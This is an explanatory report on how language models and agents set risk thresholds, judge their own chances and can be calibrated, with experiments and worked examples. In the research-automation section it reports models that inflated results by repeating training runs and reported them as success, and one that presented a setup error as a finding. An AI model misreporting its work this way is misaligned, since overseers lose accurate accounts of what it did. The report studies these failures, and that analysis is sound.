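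The researchers tested five models and 120 people. The models nearly always picked the more common colour, but they staked very different amounts. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked about 90% whatever the split between colours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always staked more than 60%, GPT-4o generally less than 50%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro typically less than 30%, though it staked more when the odds were best. People staked about 25% when the odds were poor and considerably more as the odds improved.

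Staking 90% every time can be a reasonable strategy. If a winning bet earns as many points as the player staked, any bet on the more common colour gains points on average, so a player who wants the highest average total should always stake as much as possible. The two models that did so had the highest scores. A player who wants to maximise the average logarithm of their points should stake a fraction 2p − 1 of them, where p is the chance of winning. That is 20% for a 6-to-4 split and 80% for a 9-to-1 split, which is closer to how people behaved. The constant stakes may therefore reflect a different goal rather than a failure to notice the odds.

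This experiment avoids a problem with the programming contracts, where the prompt included an instruction to be cautious. Because it covers only one domain, though, it shows that appetite for risk differs between models but not whether one model's appetite differs between domains. Researchers could test that by replacing the boxes with court cases or drug trials and keeping the odds the same.

### Stable styles in poker

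In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play Texas hold'em poker. They measured how often each model put chips into the pot in the first round of betting, not counting forced bets. At tables with six copies of the same model, GPT-5.4 did so in about 45% of hands, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in roughly 18% to 23%. These differences were larger than the variation between sessions of the same model. At tables with a mix of models, GPT-5.4 became bolder and Gemini more cautious, while the other four models didn't change significantly.

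The researchers then raised the larger forced bet in three steps, from 10 chips to 200, while each player still started with 1,000. The share of hands Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered fell by an average of about 4.8 percentage points per step. GPT-5.4's fell by about 2.3, though GPT-5.4 cut back more on raising the bet. Gemini hardly changed. Most models also became more cautious when only their own chips were reduced. So for most of these models, risk-taking depends on the situation even within a single game.

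More cautious play isn't always better. A player with 1,000 chips who keeps folding loses a fifth of that stack each time a forced bet of 200 comes round.

Poker players also aren't told the odds, so a model that enters many hands may be willing to accept poor odds or may overestimate its chances. Rong and colleagues asked the models only for their actions, so the results can't separate risk appetite from confidence. They suggest that the different styles may come from training, which could favour caution in some models and initiative in others, but they didn't test this. One way to test it would be to compare the same model before and after a stage of training.

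### How often leading models guess

Leading models also differ widely in how often they guess at facts. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the independent AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, updates the factual test by Jackson and colleagues. It still reports the "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't fully right.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate | Date |
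|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% | October 2026 |

The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and the Google models at high effort. These settings control how much a model reasons before it answers, so they may explain part of the difference. The rates aren't comparable with the 2025 figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones.

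A model can have a high rate and still know a lot. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), only Claude Fable 5.2 answers more of the questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra.

A high hallucination rate doesn't necessarily show poor judgement either. Suppose a well-calibrated model is 60% confident on each of 100 questions, and a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns. It should answer all of them, since answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence. It will get about 60 right and 40 wrong, for a score of about 20, but its hallucination rate will be 100% because it declined none of the questions it failed. The rate can also rise because a model overestimates its chances or accepts lower ones, so it doesn't measure risk appetite alone.

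Artificial Analysis breaks down results by domain, but for the net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This can hide differences in guessing. For example, a model might get 60% right and 20% wrong in law, get 45% right and 5% wrong in health, and decline the remaining questions. Its net score would be 40 in both, but its hallucination rate would be 50% in law and 9% in health. The breakdown also colours each domain's scores relative to other models' scores, so it can't show in which domains a given model guesses most.

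### Does scoring teach models to guess?

Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary scoring rewards bluffing, which may explain why models guess so much. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It gets 60 right if it abstains on the other 40, and about 70 right and 30 wrong if it guesses. A developer who compares two versions of a model by accuracy will therefore prefer the one that guesses. If each wrong answer lost a point, guessing would lower the score from 60 to about 40.

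The published results show how much the scoring can matter. Let a be a model's accuracy, h its hallucination rate and N its net score, all as fractions. Then

N = a − h(1 − a), so a = (N + h)/(1 + h).

Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 0.48, which implies that it got about 65% right and about 17% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 0.54 implies about 59% right and about 5% wrong. Carbon scores higher despite its lower accuracy because each wrong answer loses a point. The two would tie if the penalty were about half a point.

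This argument could explain differences between domains if the scoring or the chance of a lucky guess differs between them. A guess on a four-option medical exam has at least a 25% chance of being right, while a guess at an obscure date has almost none. Training on such tests might therefore encourage more guessing in subjects that developers usually test with multiple-choice questions. Artificial Analysis (2025) also accepts that unsuccessful attempts can be useful in some work, such as coding new features, but argues that a model should never make up facts. On that view, a lower threshold for attempting a task could be sensible in programming.

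The incentive to guess can't be the whole explanation, though. Developers compete on many of the same tests, yet their models' hallucination rates range from 4% to 59%. Stating a penalty for wrong guesses in the instructions might not stop the guessing, since it had little effect in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Training with such penalties might work better, because the model would then lose reward when it guessed wrong.

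Some scoring has already changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's overall index now gives a 10% weight to accuracy on the factual test and 5% to avoiding hallucination. Suppose a model gets 66 of 100 questions right, gets 17 wrong and declines 17. Its hallucination rate is 50%, because it answered wrongly on half of the 34 questions it didn't get right. One more right answer would add 0.10 points to the index for accuracy but subtract about 0.08 for hallucination, because the 17 errors would then be a larger share of the remaining 33 questions. One more wrong answer would subtract about 0.15. An extra guess would therefore be expected to raise the score only if its chance of being right was above about 86%. But the index gives another 10% of its weight to HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, where only right answers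 count and any guess can help.

### Separating appetite from self-assessment

An experimenter could separate risk appetite from self-assessment by offering the model three kinds of bet in each domain, with the same payoffs throughout. The first would be on an outside event with a stated chance of winning, such as whether a court will uphold a contract when it has upheld 70 of 100 similar ones. The second would be on whether the model's own answer is right, and the experimenter would tell it how often it gets such questions right. The third would also be on its own answer, but without that information. For each kind, the experimenter would find the chance of winning at which the model accepts half the bets.

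The following invented results illustrate each explanation. The first figure is for a familiar domain and the second for an unfamiliar one. The model's estimates of its own accuracy are correct except in the last row, where they are too high by 10 percentage points in the familiar domain and 25 in the unfamiliar one.

| Explanation | Outside event, odds stated | Own answer, success rate stated | Own answer, nothing stated (actual accuracy) |
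|---|---|---|---|
| Different risk appetite | 60% / 75% | 60% / 75% | 60% / 75% |
| Competence effect | 70% / 70% | 65% / 75% | 65% / 75% |
| Overconfidence | 70% / 70% | 70% / 70% | 60% / 45% |

Only a difference in risk appetite would affect the bets on outside events. A competence effect would appear once the model bet on its own answers, even if it knew its success rate. Overconfidence would appear only when the model had to judge its own chances, where it would make the model bolder in the unfamiliar domain. Real models may show all three effects, so the experimenter would measure how much the gap between domains changes from one kind of bet to the next.

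The experimenter would need to choose the stakes carefully, because with small sums a model may calculate the average payoff and use the same threshold everywhere, as many did in the lotteries by Fish and colleagues. The wording could also change what the model takes the payoffs to be. For example, a model might avoid a medical bet because it associates medical mistakes with harm to patients, so the prompt should make clear that only points are at stake. The model might also not believe the success rate it is given, so the experimenter should ask for its confidence again after stating that rate.

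Training experiments could test this more directly. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) describes training versions of Qwen2.5-7B to follow different attitudes to risk and then giving them the DOSPERT questionnaire. Researchers could similarly train one copy of a model with heavy penalties for mistakes in medicine and light ones in programming, and another copy with the penalties reversed. If each copy became bolder where its penalties were light, while its accuracy and confidence stayed the same, that would show that training alone can create different risk appetites. It wouldn't show that existing models acquired their differences this way, because developers rarely publish the rewards they used in each domain.

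## What happens when an agent works in an unfamiliar domain?

An agent may carry its habits from a domain it knows into one where it is less skilled. For example, a company might first use an agent for Python programming and later have it handle insurance claims. The agent's threshold for acting could stay the same while its accuracy fell. The amount of harm would then depend mostly on whether its confidence fell too.

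### The same threshold in a new domain

Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of tasks in its usual domain and 60% in a new one. Success earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and failure loses 4, so the threshold for attempting a task is a 0.80 chance of success. An attempt earns an average of 0.90 − 0.10 × 4 = +0.50 points in the usual domain and 0.60 − 0.40 × 4 = −1.00 in the new one.

The agent should still use a threshold of 0.80, because the payoffs haven't changed. If its confidence drops to 0.60 along with its accuracy, it declines every task in the new domain and loses nothing. If its confidence stays at 0.90, it attempts them all and loses about 100 points on 100 tasks, twice what it gains from 100 tasks in its usual domain.

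The agent can stop without noticing the whole drop in its accuracy. At L = 4, it stops if its confidence falls by just over 10 percentage points, though the fall required depends on the loss.

| Loss L | Threshold | Payoff per attempt at 90% accuracy | Payoff per attempt at 60% accuracy | Fall in confidence that stops the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.80 | +0.20 | none needed, since acting still pays |
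| 2 | 0.67 | +0.70 | −0.20 | about 23 points |
| 4 | 0.80 | +0.50 | −1.00 | 10 points |
| 8 | 0.89 | +0.10 | −2.60 | about 1 point |

When a failure loses many points, a small drop in confidence is enough to make the agent stop, but an agent whose confidence doesn't drop at all loses the most. When a failure loses fewer points, the agent's confidence has to track its accuracy more closely. At L = 2, an agent whose confidence falls by only half as much as its accuracy still has a confidence of 0.75, so it carries on and loses 0.20 points per attempt.

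These figures are for a new domain where every task is equally hard. If the agent instead succeeds on 90% of the tasks in one half and 30% in the other, its average is still 60%. At L = 4, an agent that could tell the two halves apart would attempt only the easier one and gain 0.25 points per task offered. An agent that knew its average but couldn't tell them apart would decline everything and gain nothing. Calibration can therefore prevent losses in a new domain, but to do useful work there the agent also needs discrimination, the ability to tell which tasks it is more likely to get right.

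An agent could also learn from its results. At 90% accuracy, it would fail four or more of ten tasks only about 1% of the time, compared with 62% of the time at 60% accuracy. Four failures in ten would therefore be a good sign that its accuracy had dropped, though the agent would lose 10 points on average over those ten tasks. This works only if the agent finds out which attempts failed. Outside a test, there may be nobody to tell it, and it would have to judge its own work.

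### How well do agents predict their own success?

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested that kind of judgement on 100 software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The problems typically require changes to several files, and an attempt can take about 15 minutes. Three models wrote the solutions. For each solution, another copy of the model that wrote it then estimated the chance of success. This copy could read files but not run the code.

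For estimates made before the attempt, the researchers gave the estimating copy only the problem and the existing code. For estimates made during the attempt, they gave it the work so far, and for those made afterwards, the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In a final variant, they prompted it to look for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate.

| Average estimated chance of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
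|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the attempt, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Seeing the finished patch didn't help the models predict success. AUROC was 0.62 before the attempt and 0.58 after it for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini, and 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude. The differences are small enough to be chance, but AUROC fell for all three. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the model from how hard the problem is. For example, a model first estimated a 45% chance of successfully adding a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser, warning that the right internal name for the setting would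 be hard to find. After seeing a neat-looking patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

The estimates fell during the work by similar amounts whether the attempt went on to succeed or fail, so the drop did not help predict which attempts would fail. Claude's average estimate was 17% at the three-quarter mark and 61% once the patch was complete, so the low figure may partly reflect how unfinished code looks. Stopping the agent whenever confidence fell below 50% would have ended many attempts that were going to succeed. In the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the confidence of the Claude Sonnet models instead rose during the work. The working agent made the estimates itself in that experiment, which may account for some of the difference.

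Another model's opinion would have added little, because the three models' estimates before the attempt fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the problems, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. Bias towards their own work can't explain the overconfidence. In a smaller test on 25 problems, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

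Looking for bugs lowered the estimates. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell about equally for good patches (11 points) and bad ones (12 points), so the model got hardly any better at telling them apart. Gemini's fell by 5 points for good patches and 18 for bad ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. This suggests that Gemini and Claude detected some errors, but the samples are too small to be sure.

If a team used these estimates to decide which patches to accept, and each good patch gained one point while each bad patch lost one, an estimate of 73% would imply an average gain of 0.46 points per patch. At GPT-5.2-Codex's actual success rate of 35%, accepting every patch would lose an average of 0.30 points per patch.

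This is evidence about hard tasks in a familiar subject, since programming is one of these models' strongest subjects. Kaddour and colleagues tested no other domain, and they note that overconfidence may differ where success is a matter of judgement. The agents also could not decline a problem, so the study measures how much they overrated themselves but not how boldly they acted.

### Specialist questions and unclear ones

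*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) looks more directly at whether models hold back in harder domains. The study put 142 factual questions, 78 classed as general and 64 as specialist, to five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. Each question had a clear version and one that left out what it referred to. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

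The models answered 98.3% of the clear questions, leaving 12 of 710 prompts unanswered. Even if all 12 had been specialist questions, the models would still have answered 96% of the specialist ones. They therefore attempted nearly all the specialist and general questions, but were much less accurate on the specialist ones. Across both versions of the questions, 57.4% of their answers to specialist questions were wrong, compared with 34.0% for general questions. On the clear versions alone, the error rate was about 52% for specialist questions, judging from the published totals, and 28.9% for general ones.

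However, the specialist group doesn't consist only of unfamiliar subjects. More than half of its questions came from TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit common misconceptions, and nearly all the rest were about clinical medicine. Fourteen questions across the two groups were unanswerable because they referred to answer options missing from the prompt. The gap remains without them, with error rates of 54.5% and 28.6%, but TruthfulQA's trick questions could explain it as much as a lack of specialist knowledge.

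When it was unclear what a question referred to, the models asked for clarification or declined 33.7% of the time. The rest of the time they guessed, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the clear versions. Only 27 of the 471 answers mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption. Readers would also get little warning from the wording of the answers, since models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to unclear questions and 22.3% of those to clear ones.

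None of this shows that the models misjudged their chances. The prompt contained an instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" but no penalty for mistakes, so a model might have answered even if it estimated that it was probably wrong. Scoring can also encourage guessing. The two graders initially marked many requests for clarification as errors, and Sadi and colleagues had to correct 247 labels. A developer who made the same mistake in training would penalise models for asking.

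The result matters for agents because people often give incomplete instructions. An agent told to "restart the server" when there are two must also either ask or guess. If it guesses as readily as these models did, its user may not learn that it made an assumption until after it has restarted the wrong one.

### When the right answer is missing

In medicine, the safest response to a doubtful case is often to gather more information. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models would hold back on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The researchers changed the instructions in one experiment and the answer options in the other. They didn't remove any patient details, although they describe the study as a test of missing clinical information.

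In their first experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings that the information might be incomplete. Without a warning, GPT-5's accuracy was 82.8% and its average confidence was 80.9%. With the strongest warning, they were 83.6% and 79.8%. Mistral 7B got about half the questions right and stayed at least 97% confident throughout. The researchers treat the steady confidence as a failure to recognise uncertainty, but the questions were as complete as before and accuracy barely changed, so a well-calibrated model had no reason to become much less confident. Mistral did overrate itself, by nearly 50 percentage points with or without a warning.

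In the second, more informative experiment, the researchers replaced the right answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option 38.2% of the time, GPT-4o mini 36.8%, Mistral 23.8%, GPT-5 19.2% and Llama 3 8B 15.6%. The most accurate model on the ordinary questions was among the least likely to abstain.

GPT-5 did lower its confidence, to an average of 69.1%. It gave a wrong answer with more than 80% confidence on 18.6% of the questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. So GPT-5 seems to have detected a problem more often than its choices suggest. This is another case in which a model's stated confidence fell without a matching change in its behavior.

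The wording of the new option makes the abstention rates hard to interpret. A question with its right answer deleted still contains all the information needed to work that answer out, so a model that did so might reject "insufficient information" as false and pick the closest remaining option. An option such as "none of the above" would have been a fairer test of whether the models knew that every answer was wrong. Researchers who want to test how models respond to missing clinical information would have to delete the symptom or test result on which the diagnosis depends.

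### Why an agent's mistakes can cost more

A wrong answer in an exam loses a fixed number of points, and a person can check an answer before relying on it. An agent's action takes effect at once, so the loss depends on whether anyone notices the failure and can undo it. Suppose someone catches a share r of failures in time and undoes each at a cost of u points, while every other failure loses D points. The average loss is then

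L = ru + (1 − r)D.

If u = 0.5, D = 20 and r = 0.9, the average loss is 2.45 points and the threshold is about 0.71. In an unfamiliar domain, an agent will probably make more mistakes and be worse at spotting them. If this lowers r to 0.5, the average loss rises to 10.25 points and the threshold to about 0.91. For an action that nobody can undo, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, r is zero and the threshold is about 0.95.

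The agent in the earlier example could keep its threshold of 0.80 only because a failure always lost 4 points. If failures are harder to catch in the new domain, an agent that keeps its old threshold will be too bold even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated.

Errors also compound over a long task. If a job has n steps that must all go right, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the job succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that is 95% confident in each step but right 90% of the time overrates itself by only 5 percentage points per step. Over ten steps, its confidence implies a 60% chance of finishing the job correctly, but the real chance is 35%, a gap of 25 points. Agents can often repair mistakes they notice, which slows the real decline, so the formula applies best to mistakes that go unnoticed.

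Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, found such a mistake when it tested whether models could do its staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a task in which GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set the limit on their output length too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. The original error could be fixed by changing one setting, but it led to a false conclusion that a reader could have acted on.

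Astra may have been too sure that its setup was sound, or it may never have considered whether it was. An agent that doesn't check its setup behaves the same way in either case. To tell the two apart, Epoch AI could have asked Astra before the runs began how likely the setup was to be right.

### Overstated results in research work

Research is a demanding test of self-assessment because the agent has to decide for itself whether an idea has worked. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a new method for training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. The target was the improvement human researchers had achieved with a recent method that neither model had seen.

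On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but only 15% after accounting for how its method slowed training. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all. Both models nevertheless wrote reports that implied success.

Sol and Fable 5 got their inflated scores partly by repeating nearly identical training runs. Results vary by chance from run to run, so the best of many runs will look good even if the method does nothing. If the scores of a useless method have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Sol's report didn't mention the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

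In their notes, both models recognised that the repeated runs would falsely raise their scores, and Fable 5 described its runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This suggests that they overstated their success without overrating their competence. Owen and Bye leave open how far the behaviour was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. It resembles the game that Arghal and colleagues analysed, in which a model that knew its real odds still claimed high confidence to win work.

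Knowing about a method also didn't guarantee that a model could carry it out. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully solved the task. A model's familiarity with a subject can therefore be a poor guide to how well it will do practical work in that subject.

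Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the wider tests of Epoch AI's own work covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of Epoch AI's standards for its employees. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that called for judgement. An agent that moved from the first kind of work to the second, perhaps within a single project, would face much the same drop as the agent in the worked example.

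A repeat in November 2026 included newer models, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard. Grades for finished work can't show whether a model detected that its work fell short. Researchers could test this by having each model predict its grade before submitting, then checking whether it revised the work for which it predicted a poor grade.

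### Evidence from deployed agents

Failures in ordinary use are hard to interpret for similar reasons. An agent that deletes the wrong files may have overrated its understanding of the system, but it may also have followed a vague instruction, had more access than it needed, or run into a software fault. An incident counts as misjudged competence only if the record shows that the agent expected to succeed and had a safer option, such as asking or stopping.

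An account in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* comes close to this description. The software company Cognition, which uses models to investigate technical incidents, says earlier models would "confidently claim the first plausible thing they discover and then stop", without searching the logs for the line that mattered. Engineers learned to ignore those models.

This is weak evidence because it comes from a customer story promoting a newer Anthropic model and gives no error rates or individual cases. The story also attributes the problem to training that pushed the models to always give an answer. If so, the models could have judged their chances of being right fairly well and answered anyway, because their threshold for answering was too low. Researchers could test which explanation fits by recording how likely the agent thought each diagnosis was to be right before it stopped searching.

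## What makes a model's boldness follow its accuracy?

A model can act too readily because its confidence is too high or because its decisions don't depend on its confidence, and a remedy for one problem may not help with the other. GPT-5-nano, for example, kept answering questions on Humanity's Last Exam even though its confidence was far below the threshold for answering, so lowering its confidence further would not have helped. A remedy should also work in domains where nobody has tuned it, because agents will face tasks their developers didn't prepare for.

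### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it rewards guessing just as accuracy-only benchmarks do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q with each answer and changed the reward to

reward = z − (q − z)².

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the squared term is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

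p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The average reward is highest when q = p, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. In domain B of the earlier worked example, the model was right 40% of the time. Stating 40% would earn it 0.16 points on average, stating either 10% or 70% would earn 0.07, and stating 100% would lose 0.20. Since the average reward for honest confidence is p², the model still gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

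Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 questions that came with source texts. For two thirds of the questions, they removed texts needed for the answer. They trained another copy of the model on maths problems, then tested both on other kinds of question.

| Training questions | Reward | Calibration error, trained domain | Calibration error, other tasks | Accuracy, other tasks |
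|---|---|---|---|---|
| With source texts | No training | 0.53 | 0.40 | 53.3% |
| With source texts | Right or wrong only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 53.9% |
| With source texts | With Brier term | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% |
| Maths | No training | 0.39 | 0.45 | 47.8% |
| Maths | Right or wrong only | 0.26 | 0.49 | 52.5% |
| Maths | With Brier term | 0.10 | 0.25 | 50.9% |

The ordinary reward improved calibration in the trained domain but made it worse elsewhere. With the Brier term, calibration error on other tasks was roughly half what it was with the ordinary reward, but still much larger than in the trained domain. On other tasks, the confidence of the copy trained on questions with source texts also separated right answers from wrong ones better than before training (AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.68), so the training did more than lower its confidence everywhere.

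This copy wrote about twice as much text per question as the one trained with the ordinary reward, because it also analysed where its answer might be wrong. Skipping the analysis cut much of the text but raised the calibration error on other tasks from 0.21 to 0.26. For maths, Damani and colleagues also tried a warm-up with 500 worked examples of such analysis. This lowered the error on other tasks to 0.18, but accuracy on those tasks fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's.

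*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this kind of training can reinforce only the confidence values that the model produces during training. If a model almost always states 90% or more, the reward has few examples of 40% confidence to reinforce. The reward also requires an answer key, which doesn't exist for much of the work that agents do. Damani and colleagues kept only maths problems with numerical answers, because mistakes in automatic marking can destabilise training.

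### When the reward backfires

If the Brier term counts double, an honest model scores an average of p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. At p = 0.40 the model scores −0.08 on average, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. Doubling the weight therefore encourages the model to give up on any question it would probably get wrong.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found this behaviour in a small Qwen 2.5 model. Compared with training for correctness alone, doubling the weight cut accuracy on questions with missing source texts from 63% to 53% for easy questions and from 21% to 10% for hard ones. On one set of maths problems, accuracy fell from between 39% and 53%, depending on difficulty, to almost zero, but on another it barely changed.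 With the original weight, accuracy stayed within about 2 percentage points of what training for correctness alone achieved.

Some of the models that gave up wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A model that did this on every question would be perfectly calibrated but useless, so developers need to check accuracy alongside calibration.

### Carrying a correction into another domain

Recalibration corrects a model's confidence without changing the model. A developer collects answers known to be right or wrong and fits a formula that brings the model's confidence closer to its accuracy. In temperature scaling, the formula divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant. With a constant of 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so 90% confidence becomes 75%. Temperature scaling can't move confidence from above 50% to below it, but Platt scaling can because it also adds a constant.

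These formulas normally keep the answers in the same order of confidence, so they can't improve discrimination. If a formula lowers 90% confidence to 75%, acting when the corrected confidence is at least 75% is the same as acting when the original confidence is at least 90%. Recalibration therefore only changes the threshold, and the right change differs between domains. In the worked example, the model overrated itself by 5 percentage points in domain A and 30 in domain B. Subtracting 5 percentage points in both domains would leave its confidence 25 percentage points too high in B, while subtracting 30 in both would lower its confidence in A from 90% to 60%. With a loss of 3 points per failure, the model would then decline every task in A, even though each is worth 0.40 points on average.

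In a September 2026 audit, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab tested how well corrections transfer between eight domains, including school maths, programming and summarisation. Models acted as judges, giving the probability that another model's answer was right. The main test combined each of eight judges with every ordered pair of domains, for a total of 448 transfers. The researchers fitted most corrections on answers from outside the new domain, then measured the Brier score (lower is better) in the new domain.

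| Correction | Answers used to fit it | Average Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.414 | n/a |
| Platt scaling | 24 from one other domain | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from one other domain | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | all the other domains | 0.251 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new domain | 0.243 | 9% |

Correcting confidence with sixteen checked answers from the new domain worked better than any correction from other domains. But always estimating 50% would score 0.25, so even the best correction was barely better than having no information. Most of the improvement seems to come from moving very bad confidence estimates towards 50%.

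Correcting a model's confidence with Platt scaling from another domain may harm the best models most, because their confidence was better to begin with. For four stronger judges, it made 55% of transfers worse. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it worsened the average Brier score from 0.232 to about 0.284. Sonnet was the only frontier model in the audit, however, and one is too few to be sure.

Afrin and Shihab found only a weak correlation (0.25) between the difference in accuracy across the two domains and the harm from a correction called Platt scaling, and it could have been due to chance. With answers from a different model, the correlation fell to 0.09. They also proved that data without known outcomes can't guarantee a good correction. Suppose every answer in a new domain has the same confidence, and either 25% or 75% of the answers are right. The data look the same in both cases, so the corrected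 confidence must be at least 25 points off in one of them. So somebody has to check answers in the new domain, just as an agent has to find out which of its attempts failed before it can learn from them.

Recalibration can also cause a system to withhold useful answers. In another test, a system accepted an answer when confidence was at least 50%, and each abstention carried a penalty of 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on the other domains cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728. Always abstaining would have given an average penalty of 0.5.

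The audit's main limitation is that the judges rated other models' answers. Models tend to be more confident in answers presented as their own, so corrections for self-assessment could transfer differently. Each domain also had only 40 questions, so the result of any single transfer is unreliable.

### Splitting the decision into steps

Better confidence estimates don't help if the model ignores them when deciding. Wu, Tam and colleagues looked for the cause in 100 replies to science questions with stated rewards and penalties. Only four replies calculated the expected payoff (all correctly), compared with 95 of 100 replies to pure gambles. In one reply without this calculation, the model estimated a 95% chance of being right but concluded that a possible loss of 8 points outweighed a gain of 1. At 95%, answering was worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points on average.

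Their remedy is to ask for the answer, the confidence and the decision in three separate requests. The confidence request repeats only the letter of the chosen answer, because models were more overconfident when they also saw their own reasoning.

| Questions | Average score, one request | Average score, three requests |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | −0.36 | 0.01 |
| Medical exams | −0.57 | −0.16 |
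| Graduate-level science | −3.47 | −1.31 |

These scores are averages over six models, with 1 point for a right answer and a loss of 8 for a wrong one. The method needed no tuning and helped in all three domains, but in medicine and science the models still scored below the 0 they would have gotten by refusing every question. The final step uses the model's confidence without correcting it, so any overconfidence affects the decision. The two reasoning models in the study, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also improved on the science questions but stayed below 0.

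The method takes more time and money because it needs three requests instead of one. It also makes models refuse too often when guessing would score better on average than refusing. When a right answer earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 1, the method cut GPT-4o mini's score on the science questions from 25% of the maximum to 12%. A developer can avoid this by not offering the option to refuse in such cases, or by having ordinary software apply the threshold to the model's confidence.

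### Training a model to follow a threshold

A developer can also train the decision rule into the model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) put a target accuracy t in the prompt, gave 1 point for a right answer and deducted t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. Under this scoring, answering beats abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above t.

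An earlier attempt with the same rewards had failed because the model behaved the same at every target. He and colleagues attribute this to the training algorithm, which compares several replies to the same question by subtracting their average reward from each reward, then dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose half the replies are wrong and half abstain. A wrong reply loses 1 point at a target of 0.5 and 9 points at a target of 0.9, but after the division it counts as −1 in both cases and abstaining counts as +1, so the difference in penalty size is lost. The researchers removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets so that large penalties wouldn't destabilise training.

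As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model did decline more questions (from about 19% to 49%), and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. The 30-billion-parameter version's results depended heavily on the domain. In the following table, the shortfall is how far the accuracy of that model's answers fell below the target, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 0.9.

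| Test | Accuracy when it must answer | Shortfall, ordinary training | Shortfall, target training |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 94.8% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Competition maths | 27.3% | 22.1 points | 0 points |
| Questions with source texts | 66.6% | 3.8 points | 0.9 points |
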